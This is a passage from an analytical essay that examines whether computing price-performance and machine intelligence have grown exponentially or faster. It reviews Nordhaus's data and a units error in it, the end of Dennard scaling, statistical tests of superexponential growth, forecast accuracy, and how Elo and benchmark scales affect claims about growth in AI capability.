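The pre-war rate is too small, and its margin of error too large, to distinguish it from zero. A statistical test put the break in 1944, although neighbouring years fit nearly as well. The timing makes sense, because in those years engineers switched from mechanical parts to relays and vacuum tubes and worked out how to store a program in a computer's memory. Costs were halving every year and a half well before the integrated circuit, so Moore's law can't be the original cause of the trend.

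Official statistics show much slower progress. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by roughly 20 percent a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus's cost of computing fell by about 50 percent a year. One reason is that the government's statisticians adjusted for a computer's components rather than its measured speed. Nordhaus puts more weight on the fact that buyers now pay for much besides computation. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the price of an $809 Dell computer. But by his own estimate, leaving out the extras would change the rate of decline only from 45 to 48 percent a year, so they explain little of the gap.

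### How a break can look like acceleration

A smooth upward curve can fit a series well enough to hide a single break in its growth rate. Suppose that computing per dollar stayed constant from 1885 to 1945 and then doubled every 18 months until 2005, with no further acceleration. A parabola fitted to the logarithms of this series explains almost 99 percent of the variation. Its largest error, around 1945, is a factor of 13. An error of that size would be hard to notice in the real data, since the machines of 1946 to 1949 in Nordhaus's 2002 table differ about 1,600-fold in cost per computation.

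The parabola gives poor forecasts, however. It implies that the doubling time had already fallen to 12 or 13 months by 2005 and would keep falling. If the true series went on doubling every 18 months, the parabola's value for 2025 would be about 1,400 times too high.

The post-war data alone are a better test, since steady acceleration should appear there too. Costs took longer to halve in each successive decade from 1945 to 1985, whereas Kurzweil's double exponential requires the opposite. His formula has a doubling time of about a year and a half in 1980, less than half Nordhaus's figure for that decade. The best evidence for acceleration is the change around 1985. Costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent afterwards, and correcting for the suspected error around 1980 would reduce this difference without removing it. But growth was slower again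 after 1995. Nordhaus's series therefore looks more like a piecewise exponential, with breaks around 1944 and 1985, than a curve that steepens continuously.

### A gap of seven orders of magnitude

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, noticed that a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 draft differed from other sources by a factor of around ten million, and suspected that an axis was mislabelled. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018), which later republished his data in a more convenient form, includes a warning that nobody at the project had had time to look into the discrepancy.

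The 2002 draft contains enough detail to explain it. The labels describe the cost of a machine that can do a million operations *per second*, but the numbers are the cost of doing a million operations. One of the last machines in the table, a Dell computer from 2002, cost $998 in 1996 dollars and had a power of 2,760 million units a second. Capacity for a million units a second therefore cost about 36 cents, but the table lists a capital cost of one hundred-millionth of a dollar, which is 36 million times less.

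Nordhaus's method of costing a machine's use produces exactly this factor. A year's use is 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds, and costs 20 percent of the purchase price, so one second costs the price divided by 36 million. (The rates in the draft's text add up to 30 percent, but the figures in its table fit 20 percent, the total in the published article.) Including operating costs nearly triples the Dell's cost per second and reduces the factor to about 13 million, or seven orders of magnitude.

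The 2007 article follows the same practice. It gives the labour cost of a million hand computations as 278 hours, the time a person takes at one per second. It gives the price of the same work as $458 in 2006 dollars, or $1.65 an hour, which is a plausible wage for a nineteenth-century clerk.

The wrong label has almost no effect on growth rates, because dividing every machine's price by the same number doesn't change the slope of the trend. AI Impacts found that the growth rate in Nordhaus's data since the 1940s, about tenfold every five years, was close to that in two other datasets, though one of them shares much of his data. But because of the label, the absolute figures can't be used to estimate what a computer of a given power costs until the reader converts them. Readers can also misread the units, because one floating-point operation, the usual unit for scientific computing and AI,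 counts as roughly 475 of Nordhaus's units in the 2007 article.

### Processors from 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton extended the series to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. They used the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions of the SPEC benchmark and linked them through computers tested on more than one version. One Cisco server, for example, scored 83 on a 2006 test and 9.86 on its 2017 equivalent, so they multiplied the newer scores by 8.4. They kept Nordhaus's method of calculating the cost of using a machine but applied it to the prices of chips instead of whole computers.

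Like Nordhaus, they fitted a separate trend to each period. They placed one breakpoint in 2005, soon after a change in how chips improve, and another in 2015, mainly to keep the periods similar in length. The paper reports average declines in cost of 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4 percent a year, but these figures are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so a rate of 100 would be a tenfold fall in cost every year. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, which would make the first rate 45. The slowdown from his 61 percent for 1995 to 2006 is therefore much smaller than it appears from the printed figures.

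| Chips | Period | Printed rate | Ordinary fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 2000–2005 | 19.5 | 36 percent | 1.5 years |
| CPUs | 2005–2015 | 9.0 | 19 percent | 3.4 years |
| CPUs | 2015–2022 | 1.4 | 3 percent | 21 years |
| Graphics processors | 2006–2015 | 14.2 | 28 percent | 2.1 years |
| Graphics processors | 2015–2022 | 8.1 | 17 percent | 3.7 years |

The average halving time of 21 years probably overstates the recent slowdown. It covers four types of test, and on one of them, the speed of a single floating-point task, costs rose by about 15 percent a year. Without that test, the average is just under eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing, and later the pandemic's chip shortages, may have kept prices up.

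The results also depend on the choice of breakpoints. When Coyle and Hampton moved them to 2006, 2013 and 2017, they found that CPU costs stopped falling between 2013 and 2017 and then fell again, halving about every 4.7 years. The slowdown since the early 2000s appears with either set of breakpoints, but the near standstill lasts only a few years with the new ones.

### The end of Dennard scaling

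The change that led Coyle and Hampton to choose 2005 was the end of Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who described the principle with colleagues in 1974. For about three decades it let chipmakers fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without producing more heat. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

$$C\,V^2 f$$

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its former length and width. Its capacitance also falls to about 0.7, the voltage can fall to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7² and by 1.4 gives about one half. The transistor also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, and the total power stays the same.

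This stopped working around 2004, when chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage at the same pace because transistors leaked too much current. At a fixed voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so twice as many on the same chip produce twice the heat. Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds nearly constant and putting several processors, or cores, on each chip.

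Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. In Coyle and Hampton's data, the speed of a single integer task doubled about every 2.4 years before 2005, every 4.3 years over the next decade, and every 8 years after 2015. The number of such tasks a computer could finish in a given time kept doubling every 2 to 2.5 years until 2015, and about every 4 years after that. The slowdown therefore appears ten years earlier in single-task speed than in total output.

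### Graphics processors and AI chips

Neural networks run well on chips with many cores, because training and running them consist largely of multiplications that the cores can do at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for video games, have thousands of small cores, and AI developers adopted them widely from about 2010.

Coyle and Hampton found that GPU costs also fell more slowly after 2015 than before, but still much faster than CPU costs. Their rates imply that GPU costs halved every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years after, if the logarithms are base 10. They don't state the base, and natural logarithms would give 4.9 and 8.5 years. However, they got nearly the same rates when they repeated the calculation with an equation that uses base 10, so the shorter times are right.

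How much the GPUs offset the slowdown in CPUs depends on how much computing people do on each, and Coyle and Hampton had no direct data on that. If GPUs' share of computing rose from 1 percent in 2006 to about 5 percent in 2022, the combined cost halved about every 16 years after 2015. If their share reached 50 percent, the cost halved every 3.6 years. The cheapest hardware available at any time showed a similar slowdown. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that the cost of computing on such hardware was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or halving every 3 to 5 years. Over the previous quarter of a century, it had fallen tenfold every 4 years, or halved every 14 or 15 months.

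Chips made for AI have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in late 2024 that the performance per dollar of leading AI hardware was rising by about 30 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years. In 2025 Stanford's AI Index, which uses Epoch AI's hardware data, described costs as falling by 30 percent a year, which would halve them every 1.9 years. But a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar is only a 23 percent fall in cost. The error is the reverse of the one Tuomi made with computer prices. The total computation used to train AI has grown much faster than either rate, mostly because developers have bought more chips and run them for longer.

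Energy efficiency has become nearly as important as price, because power and cooling limit how many chips a data centre can hold. The engineer Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the number of computations per unit of electricity had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. Koomey later found that since 2000 each doubling had taken more than two and a half years. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of leading AI hardware grew 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years.

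Nvidia's specifications for its main AI chips imply a slower pace. The V100 of 2017 does 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and uses 300 watts. The B200 of 2024 does about 2,250 trillion and uses 1,000 watts. It is 18 times as fast, but part of that gain comes from using more power. Its efficiency is only 5.4 times as high, which means efficiency doubled every 2.9 years. The gain looks larger if the B200 uses 4-bit numbers, because it can then do four times as many operations a second, which would cut the doubling time for efficiency to 1.6 years. The B300, which followed in 2025, is no faster at 16-bit work but about one and a half times as fast at 4-bit.

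The same choice affects one of Nordhaus's forecasts. In 2002 he extended the growth rate of the time, about 80 percent a year, and projected that a machine doing 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations a second would cost around $2,000 by 2025. In January 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at $1,999. It does about 105 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second, which is a tenth of the projected figure, or just under a fifth after allowing for inflation, but it exceeds the projection in 4-bit arithmetic.

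No recent series for AI chips shows the steadily shrinking doubling time that Kurzweil's original formula requires. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* estimated in 2023 that computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030 if the superexponential trend held, and about 10 times cheaper if growth was only exponential. At Epoch AI's rate of 30 percent a year, price-performance would improve about sixfold over those seven years. A thousandfold improvement would require a doubling every eight or nine months.

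## A statistical test of faster-than-exponential growth

If computing has accelerated in the relative sense, its doubling time must have shrunk, and a statistical test should detect this in a long enough record. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ran such a test in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* and rejected a constant doubling time in all six records they examined. They couldn't tell which faster curve was the right one, which matters more for forecasting a singularity.

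### The six records

The data came from a database that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT published in 2006. It has two measures for each of three tasks.

| Task | Performance | Performance for the money | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | Megabits per dollar | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical discs |
| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, adjusted for distance and cost | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
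| Computation | Million instructions per second | Million instructions per second per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Five of the six records go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to each on a semi-log plot and concluded that all six were roughly exponential.

The six tests are not independent, because each pair of measures covers the same technologies. AI Impacts notes that Koh and Magee's figures for computation per dollar come largely from Moravec, as do many of Nordhaus's. So for computing, Nagy and colleagues applied a better method to mostly the same machines that earlier studies had used.

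Nagy and colleagues followed Koh and Magee in using only record-setting machines, those that no earlier machine in the database had surpassed. Gaps in the data therefore matter less, because leaving out a machine that set no record doesn't change the result. But overrating a machine does more harm than underrating one, because an overrated machine becomes a false record and hides the true records that follow, while an underrated one just drops out. They left out one entry known to be wrong, a 2001 supercomputer called the AlphaServer SC ES45, whose error Magee confirmed in 2009. An error so close to the end of the data can distort the results more than one in the middle, because it affects how steep the fitted curve is at the end.

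### One parameter for three shapes

A straight-line fit can't detect a bend. Nagy and colleagues therefore used a more flexible formula:

$$\log y(t) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr)+\varepsilon(t)$$

Here *y* is performance, *α* and *β* set the position and pace of the trend, and *ε* is the deviation from it. The shape depends on *λ* (lambda). As *λ* approaches zero, the first term on the right becomes *α* + *βt*, which is the ordinary exponential. Leaving out *ε* and differentiating gives

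$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt}=\beta\,y^{-\lambda}$$

This is the growth equation from the start of the report, with *b* equal to −*λ*. A negative *λ* means hyperbolic growth, and a positive one means growth slower than exponential. If *λ* is 1, for example, performance rises in a straight line.

In this model the doubling time also changes linearly, by 0.69 × *λ* years per year. Kurzweil's three round doubling times fit this pattern exactly. If *λ* is negative, the doubling time reaches zero in the year −(*α* + 1/*λ*)/*β*, when the formula gives infinite performance. The model cannot describe a doubling time that keeps shrinking without reaching zero, so it will produce a singularity date for any record of faster-than-exponential growth, whether or not that growth is leading to a singularity.

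Nagy and colleagues also derive this family of curves from a theory of invention. Suppose an innovation needs many separate steps and is complete only when the last one is done, and let *F*(*t*) be the probability that it has arrived by time *t*. They assume that unit cost depends only on *F*, falls as *F* rises, and adds up across independent technologies. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so cost is proportional to −log *F*. With enough roughly independent steps, extreme-value statistics gives *F* one of three standard forms, and the reciprocal of the cost is the curve above. If *λ* is negative, *F* reaches 1 and cost falls to zero at a fixed date. The theory doesn't explain why there should be such a date, since *λ* can have either sign and its sign is estimated from the data.

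### Allowing for correlated errors

An ordinary regression treats every data point as separate evidence. This is a mistake with technology records, because a technology that is ahead of its trend one year will probably still be ahead the next. Nagy and colleagues assumed that the correlation between two deviations fades with the time between them:

$$\text{correlation}=e^{-|t-t'|/\rho}$$

They estimated the decay time *ρ* separately for each record. If it were ten years, deviations one year apart would have a correlation of 0.90 and deviations thirty years apart a correlation of 0.05. Fifty yearly observations would then determine the average level of a flat series only about as precisely as three independent ones. Correlated deviations can also produce a run of points above the line that looks like a bend, so ignoring the correlation would greatly understate the uncertainty in the test.

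Even with this allowance, Nagy and colleagues rejected exponential growth in all six records, because *λ* was below zero by a statistically significant amount. The estimated doubling times were therefore shorter in 1950 than in 1900, and shorter again in 2000. They also calculated a singularity date for each record, but the standard errors were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

Bellina and colleagues point out that fitted dates of this kind can change substantially with the choice of the last observation. They mention a fit to GDP per person that put the singularity in 2005, close to the 2008 financial crisis, and consider the match a coincidence.

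### One curve or two straight lines

A negative *λ* shows growth was faster later on, but a single jump in the growth rate would also make *λ* negative. Nagy and colleagues therefore compared the hyperbola with a plain exponential, a two-piece exponential and Kurzweil's double exponential. Jurvetson had warned them that people who divide a record into segments by eye can support any conclusion they like, so they estimated the two-piece curve's breakpoint from the data as part of the fit.

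More flexible curves nearly always fit better, even when the extra flexibility only follows noise. To correct for this, Nagy and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

*L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the observed data. *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and *n* is the number of data points. A lower score is better. Each extra parameter adds ln *n* to the score, so it lowers the score overall only if it makes the data more than √*n* times as likely, or about 6.3 times with 40 data points.

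| Curve | Parameters | Finite-time singularity? | Result in the six records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | No | Rejected in all six |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Yes | Better than the two-piece exponential in one |
| Double exponential | 5 | No | Worse than the hyperbola in four |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | No | Better than the hyperbola in five |

The two-piece exponential therefore scored best overall, even though it had the largest penalty. The hyperbola scored better only on transmission speed. But Nagy and colleagues judged the differences in score much too small to rank the curves. A second criterion with a smaller penalty gave similar results. They placed Kurzweil's curve third "in a very close race" and thought it might still give the best forecasts.

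They also tested the two-piece exponential directly against the plain one and rejected the plain one in all six records. The standard form of this test is somewhat too lenient, because searching many possible breakpoints will often turn up a good one by luck. But the case against the plain exponential doesn't depend on this test, since the hyperbola had already outperformed the exponential with only one extra parameter and no breakpoint.

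Nagy and colleagues doubted that the two-piece exponential would predict well, despite its scores, because a record with two trends might also have a third. This is a good objection to forecasting with the curve, but a weaker one to describing the past with it, because in computing Nordhaus's wartime break has a known cause.

The number and dates of the breaks are still open to dispute. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray divided the growth of computing performance per dollar into three stages. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. Gray and Nordhaus agree on a change around 1985, but their dates for the earlier change differ by more than a decade.

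More data might separate a bend from a break, but not a smooth curve that reaches infinity from one that doesn't. Two growth laws from a table by Ord show how close such curves can be:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A\,\log A\,\log\log A \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}=A\,\log A\,(\log\log A)^2$$

The first never becomes infinite, but the second does at a finite date. They differ only by a factor of log log *A*, which grows by just 24 percent as *A* rises a hundred-million-fold, from 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>. No historical record of computing is accurate enough to show such a difference.

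### Speed records after 2002

Machines built since Koh and Magee compiled their data allow an out-of-sample test. Three famous machines are enough to determine each type of curve for speed. ENIAC performed 5,000 additions a second in 1946, the Cray-1 supercomputer could do 160 million floating-point operations a second in 1976, and Japan's Earth Simulator reached 35.9 trillion in 2002. The hyperbola through these points becomes infinite in 2065. The two-piece exponential changes growth rate at the Cray-1, and the single exponential connects ENIAC to the Earth Simulator.

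The table compares their forecasts with the speeds of the top supercomputers on the TOP500 list, Tianhe-2 in 2013 and El Capitan in 2024, in quadrillions (10<sup>15</sup>) of operations per second.

| | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 3.1 | 270 |
| Two-piece exponential | 6.6 | 1,200 |
| Hyperbola | 33 | 155,000 |
| Recorded machine | 33.9 | 1,742 |

The hyperbola looked like an excellent forecast in 2013, but by 2024 it was almost 90 times too high, and the two-piece exponential was the closest of the three. The doubling time of the speed record had fallen to 13 months between 2002 and 2013, as the hyperbola requires, but then rose to 23 months. The two-piece exponential was also partly lucky, because its errors in the fast decade and the slow one that followed nearly cancelled out.

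The hyperbola's error depends heavily on the speed assigned to the first machine, ENIAC, which was much slower at multiplication than at addition and did fewer than 400 multiplications a second. If its speed is counted as 500 operations a second instead of 5,000, the fitted curve bends much less and its singularity moves from 2065 to about 2220. The forecast for 2024 is then only 2.3 times too high, though the one for 2013 is three times too low. A gently bent hyperbola is therefore hard to rule out from the level of speed alone. The rise in doubling time after 2013 is stronger evidence against it.

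Speed records also depend on budgets. A Cray-1 cost about $8 million, or roughly $45 million in today's money, while El Capitan cost about $600 million. AI companies have spent even more. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists the H100 at roughly $30,000, so the chips would have cost about $3 billion. Together they could in theory do about 99,000 quadrillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, almost two-thirds of the hyperbola's forecast. But the TOP500 ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, in which the same chips could do at most about 6,700 quadrillion.

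### Price-performance after 2000

Measuring computation per dollar removes the effect of bigger budgets. In data compiled for MIRI, Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series for this measure to 2014. Figures that AI Impacts took from the MIRI chart imply that computation per dollar doubled about every six years from 1892 to 1940, every 20 months from 1940 to 2000, and every 14 months from 2000 to 2014. On these averages, growth kept speeding up after 2000.

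Growth in computing sped up far less than a hyperbola requires. A hyperbola through the values for 1892, 1940 and 2000 becomes infinite around 2006. That curve bends too sharply because 1940 came at the end of the slow period, just before the wartime jump. A fit to every machine would give a later date. Even the much gentler hyperbola through Kurzweil's three doubling times, which becomes infinite in 2050, predicts 16.4 doublings between 2000 and 2014. The extended series shows 11.6, so the hyperbola overestimates growth over that period by a factor of nearly 30.

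The 14-month average also hides a slowdown. AI Impacts noticed that growth in the extended series seemed to slow sharply in its last few years, perhaps because the series covers only CPUs. But the cheapest hardware of any kind also improved more slowly in the 2010s than before. A hyperbola can't produce a slowdown, whatever its singularity date, because its doubling time can only fall.

Shrinking profit margins may also explain some of the steepness at the end of the curve fitted to Koh and Magee's original record. Semiconductor prices fell unusually fast in the late 1990s and more slowly after 2001. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that these swings partly reflected changes in the markup of prices over costs. When chipmakers accept thinner margins, computation per dollar rises without any advance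 in technology, but margins can't keep shrinking for long.

### Fast curves from steady technologies

Later work from Magee's research group has continued to model progress as exponential. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) extends the approach to 73 measures in 28 fields of technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) describes each field as improving at its own, roughly constant yearly rate. It cites Nordhaus's 2007 article as supporting evidence, but Nordhaus found that the rate for computing varied more than threefold between decades after the Second World War.

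The bend that Nagy and colleagues found could still arise if each technology improved at a constant rate. Suppose one technology doubles its performance every six years, and a rival starts far behind but doubles every two. The record follows the first technology until the rival overtakes it, and then follows the rival. On a semi-log plot, the record bends upward at that point, although neither technology's growth rate has changed. If every technology improves at a constant exponential rate, one can overtake the leader only by improving faster, so each change of leader raises the record's growth rate.

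This is a simple explanation for a record that looks superexponential over a century and exponential over a few decades. It doesn't require better computers to speed up progress. It also gives no reason to expect growth to infinity, because the record grows at a constant exponential rate after the last technology takes over, and would accelerate again only if a faster-improving technology replaced it.

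### How well do such curves predict?

Nagy and colleagues warned in 2011 that curves fitted to past data may be poor forecasts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested forecasts against later data. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and DRAM chips, in series of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted a formula using only data from before a chosen year and compared its predictions with what happened next. They repeated this for other starting years.

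They compared six formulas. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft costs, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was close behind. The two agree because total production usually grows exponentially. If production, *x*, grows at a rate *g*, then

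$$\text{cost}\propto x^{-w}\quad\text{and}\quad x\propto e^{gt}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{cost}\propto e^{-wgt}$$

where *w* measures how strongly cost responds to production. The laws would part ways if production stopped growing exponentially, and under Wright's law progress would then slow down. Their agreement so far is not much of a check on either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in most cases their forecasts miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

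The hyperbola wasn't among the six formulas, but the results give reasons to be wary of it. A formula from Nordhaus that combined time with production fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. Another formula with an extra parameter predicted poorly at long horizons. The hyperbola also has an extra parameter, and its forecasts are far more sensitive to small errors because they depend on both the current doubling time and how it changes.

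The success of Moore's law in this study is consistent with the group's earlier rejection of the exponential, because a slow change in the growth rate is barely detectable in such short series. For example, on the hyperbola through Kurzweil's doubling times, the doubling time falls only from 2.2 years in 1940 to 1.8 years in 1960.

Even exponential forecasts become unreliable after a few decades. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error rises linearly with the length of the forecast, so the error grows at an increasing rate. From data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error is a factor of two after 11 years and more than five after 21. It would reach a factor of about 50 by 2045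 if the same rule held.

Farmer and Lafond (2015) treat the problem differently in *How predictable is technological progress?*, which uses data on 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock whose effect never fades. In the simplest version, with a trend estimated from *m* years of changes, the variance of a forecast *τ* years ahead is roughly proportional to

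$$\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the trend. The second is larger than the first when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record.

Both error estimates assume exponential growth and include only uncertainty about its rate. Not knowing the shape of the curve adds much more uncertainty. The three curves in the supercomputer test all pass through the same machines in 1946 and 2002, but the highest forecast for 2024 is almost 600 times the lowest.

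## Whether more computing has meant more intelligence

A correct forecast of computing power can be used to predict machine intelligence only if intelligence grows with computing, which is the third step in the argument from history. This step is hard to test because intelligence has no unit. Researchers can count a computer's operations per second, but for intelligence they have to rely on measures of performance at particular tasks, such as a chess rating or a test score.

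### Five fields with long records

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares computing power with performance in five computing-intensive fields.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing | Growth in computing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 38 percent |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 95 percent |
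| Weather prediction | Average error in temperature, three days ahead | One-third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 51 percent |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 145 percent |
| Oil exploration | Share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 70 percent |

In each field, a tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same gain as the tenfold increase before it. Exponential growth in computing therefore brought only linear gains in performance.

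The chess record runs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones come from the computer chess championship, because by then the programs were better than any human. Thompson and colleagues measured computing by the number of positions a program examined per second. Ratings rose by 38 points a year on average, and differences in computing accounted for 88 percent of the variation in them. Positions per second also depends on the software, however, because a program that spends longer judging each position examines fewer on the same machine.

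For weather, they used the US weather agency's forecasts of daily high and low temperatures. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. One reason the error fell so little is that forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height takes eight times the computing. The error also can't keep falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing, because nine more increases would bring it to zero.

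The evidence from the last two fields is much weaker. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding contained enough information to estimate the computing used. The oil result covers only BP and rests on the assumption that, with fixed computing, the company's success rate would fall by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so on these figures computing would have raised the success rate by about 228 percentage points and the loss of easy sites would have lowered it by 294. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, which suggests that the regression couldn't separate the two trends.

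### Thirty-three million times the hardware

Thorstad uses these results to argue against step 3. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. Anyone who accepts the figure has to define intelligence so that it is true. They also have to explain why a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person would have extraordinary powers, when a far larger gain in computer intelligence, on their definition, has caused no break in human history.

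Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name another measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. Kurzweil, who defends the hypothesis, agrees with Thorstad that chess ratings rise in a straight line while computing grows exponentially.

Thorstad concludes that if intelligence grows more slowly than computing, computing would have to grow superexponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. That is true if intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing, but not for every relationship with diminishing returns. If intelligence is proportional to the square root of computing, for example, quadrupling computing only doubles intelligence, but intelligence still doubles every four years if computing doubles every two. More generally, if intelligence is proportional to computing raised to a fixed power between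 0 and 1, exponential growth in computing produces slower exponential growth in intelligence.

The data from the five fields don't rule out a power law. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents from 0.02 to 0.11. For chess, the power law accounted for 80 percent of the variation, compared with 88 percent for the logarithmic fit. For Go, the power law did better, accounting for 63 percent compared with 49 percent for the logarithmic fit. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the power-law fit predicts the logarithm of the rating instead of the rating itself.

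### What an Elo point is worth

The best reply to Thorstad is that "linear" describes the rating scale as much as it describes the programs. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player leads by *d* points, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76 percent, and a lead of 400 points about 91 percent. The odds, *E* / (1 − *E*), equal 10<sup>d/400</sup>. Each extra 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by ten, from ten to one at a 400-point lead to a hundred to one at 800 points, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

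Chess programs gained 242 points from ten times the computing, which multiplies their odds of winning by four. At 38 points a year, the odds doubled about every three years. If Thorstad's 33-million-fold increase in hardware had all gone into chess, it would have been worth about 1,800 points, which looks modest but is equivalent to odds of about 35,000 to one.

The odds are not the true measure of chess ability either. Suppose that two players keep playing until one of them is two wins ahead. Leaving draws aside, the odds of winning this longer contest are the square of the odds for a single game. Ten times the computing then multiplies the odds by 16 instead of four. They still grow exponentially, but twice as fast, even though the programs are the same. A third measure, the percentage score against a particular opponent, levels off as it approaches 100.

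Elo ratings also have no true zero. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. Calling a player rated 2,400 twice as good as one rated 1,200 therefore makes no sense. The same problem undermines the power laws for chess and Go, because their exponents would change if the zero point moved.

### Is there a right scale for intelligence?

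Walsh points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it, since exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. He then assumes that some reasonable scale exists and asks whether intelligence would grow exponentially on it. IQ can't be that scale, because test designers rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve centred on 100, so someone with an IQ of 150 isn't 50 percent more intelligent than the average person.

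Recent AI progress can be described as linear or exponential, depending on the measure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 tests into one capability scale, which works much like Elo ratings, with models as players and tests as opponents. The best models improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, and capability also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing used to train a model. But when they compared the scale with time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), each unit corresponded to a horizon about 40 times as long. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4, which converts to a horizon 48 times as long.

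Like Elo, this capability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of one of the tests. A time horizon does have a true zero and a natural unit, so it is a serious answer to Thorstad's request for a measure that grows exponentially. But it may not measure *intelligence*, because a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard, and the relationship between time and difficulty may differ from one kind of work to another.

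No single scale of intelligence seems right for every purpose. This weakens Thorstad's argument, since linear gains on one chosen scale don't show that intelligence has grown slowly. But it is a bigger problem for the singularity hypothesis, because its defenders must justify the scale on which they claim the growth of intelligence will accelerate. The most relevant scale would probably measure how much a system can contribute to building better AI, since the predicted feedback depends on that ability. Performance in the five fields doesn't measure it.

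Some comparisons avoid the problem because they don't need a scale, such as the date when a machine first beats the best human player, or how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. More computing helped programs pass the best humans at both chess and Go, but the amount required was very different. By Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as IBM's Deep Blue had used to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov about twenty years earlier.

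### Scaling laws

Some of the best data on the returns to computing come from language models, because researchers can train the same design at many sizes. These models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their "loss" measures how badly they predict it. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the excess loss, follows a scaling law, which is a power law in the computing *C* used for training:

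$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

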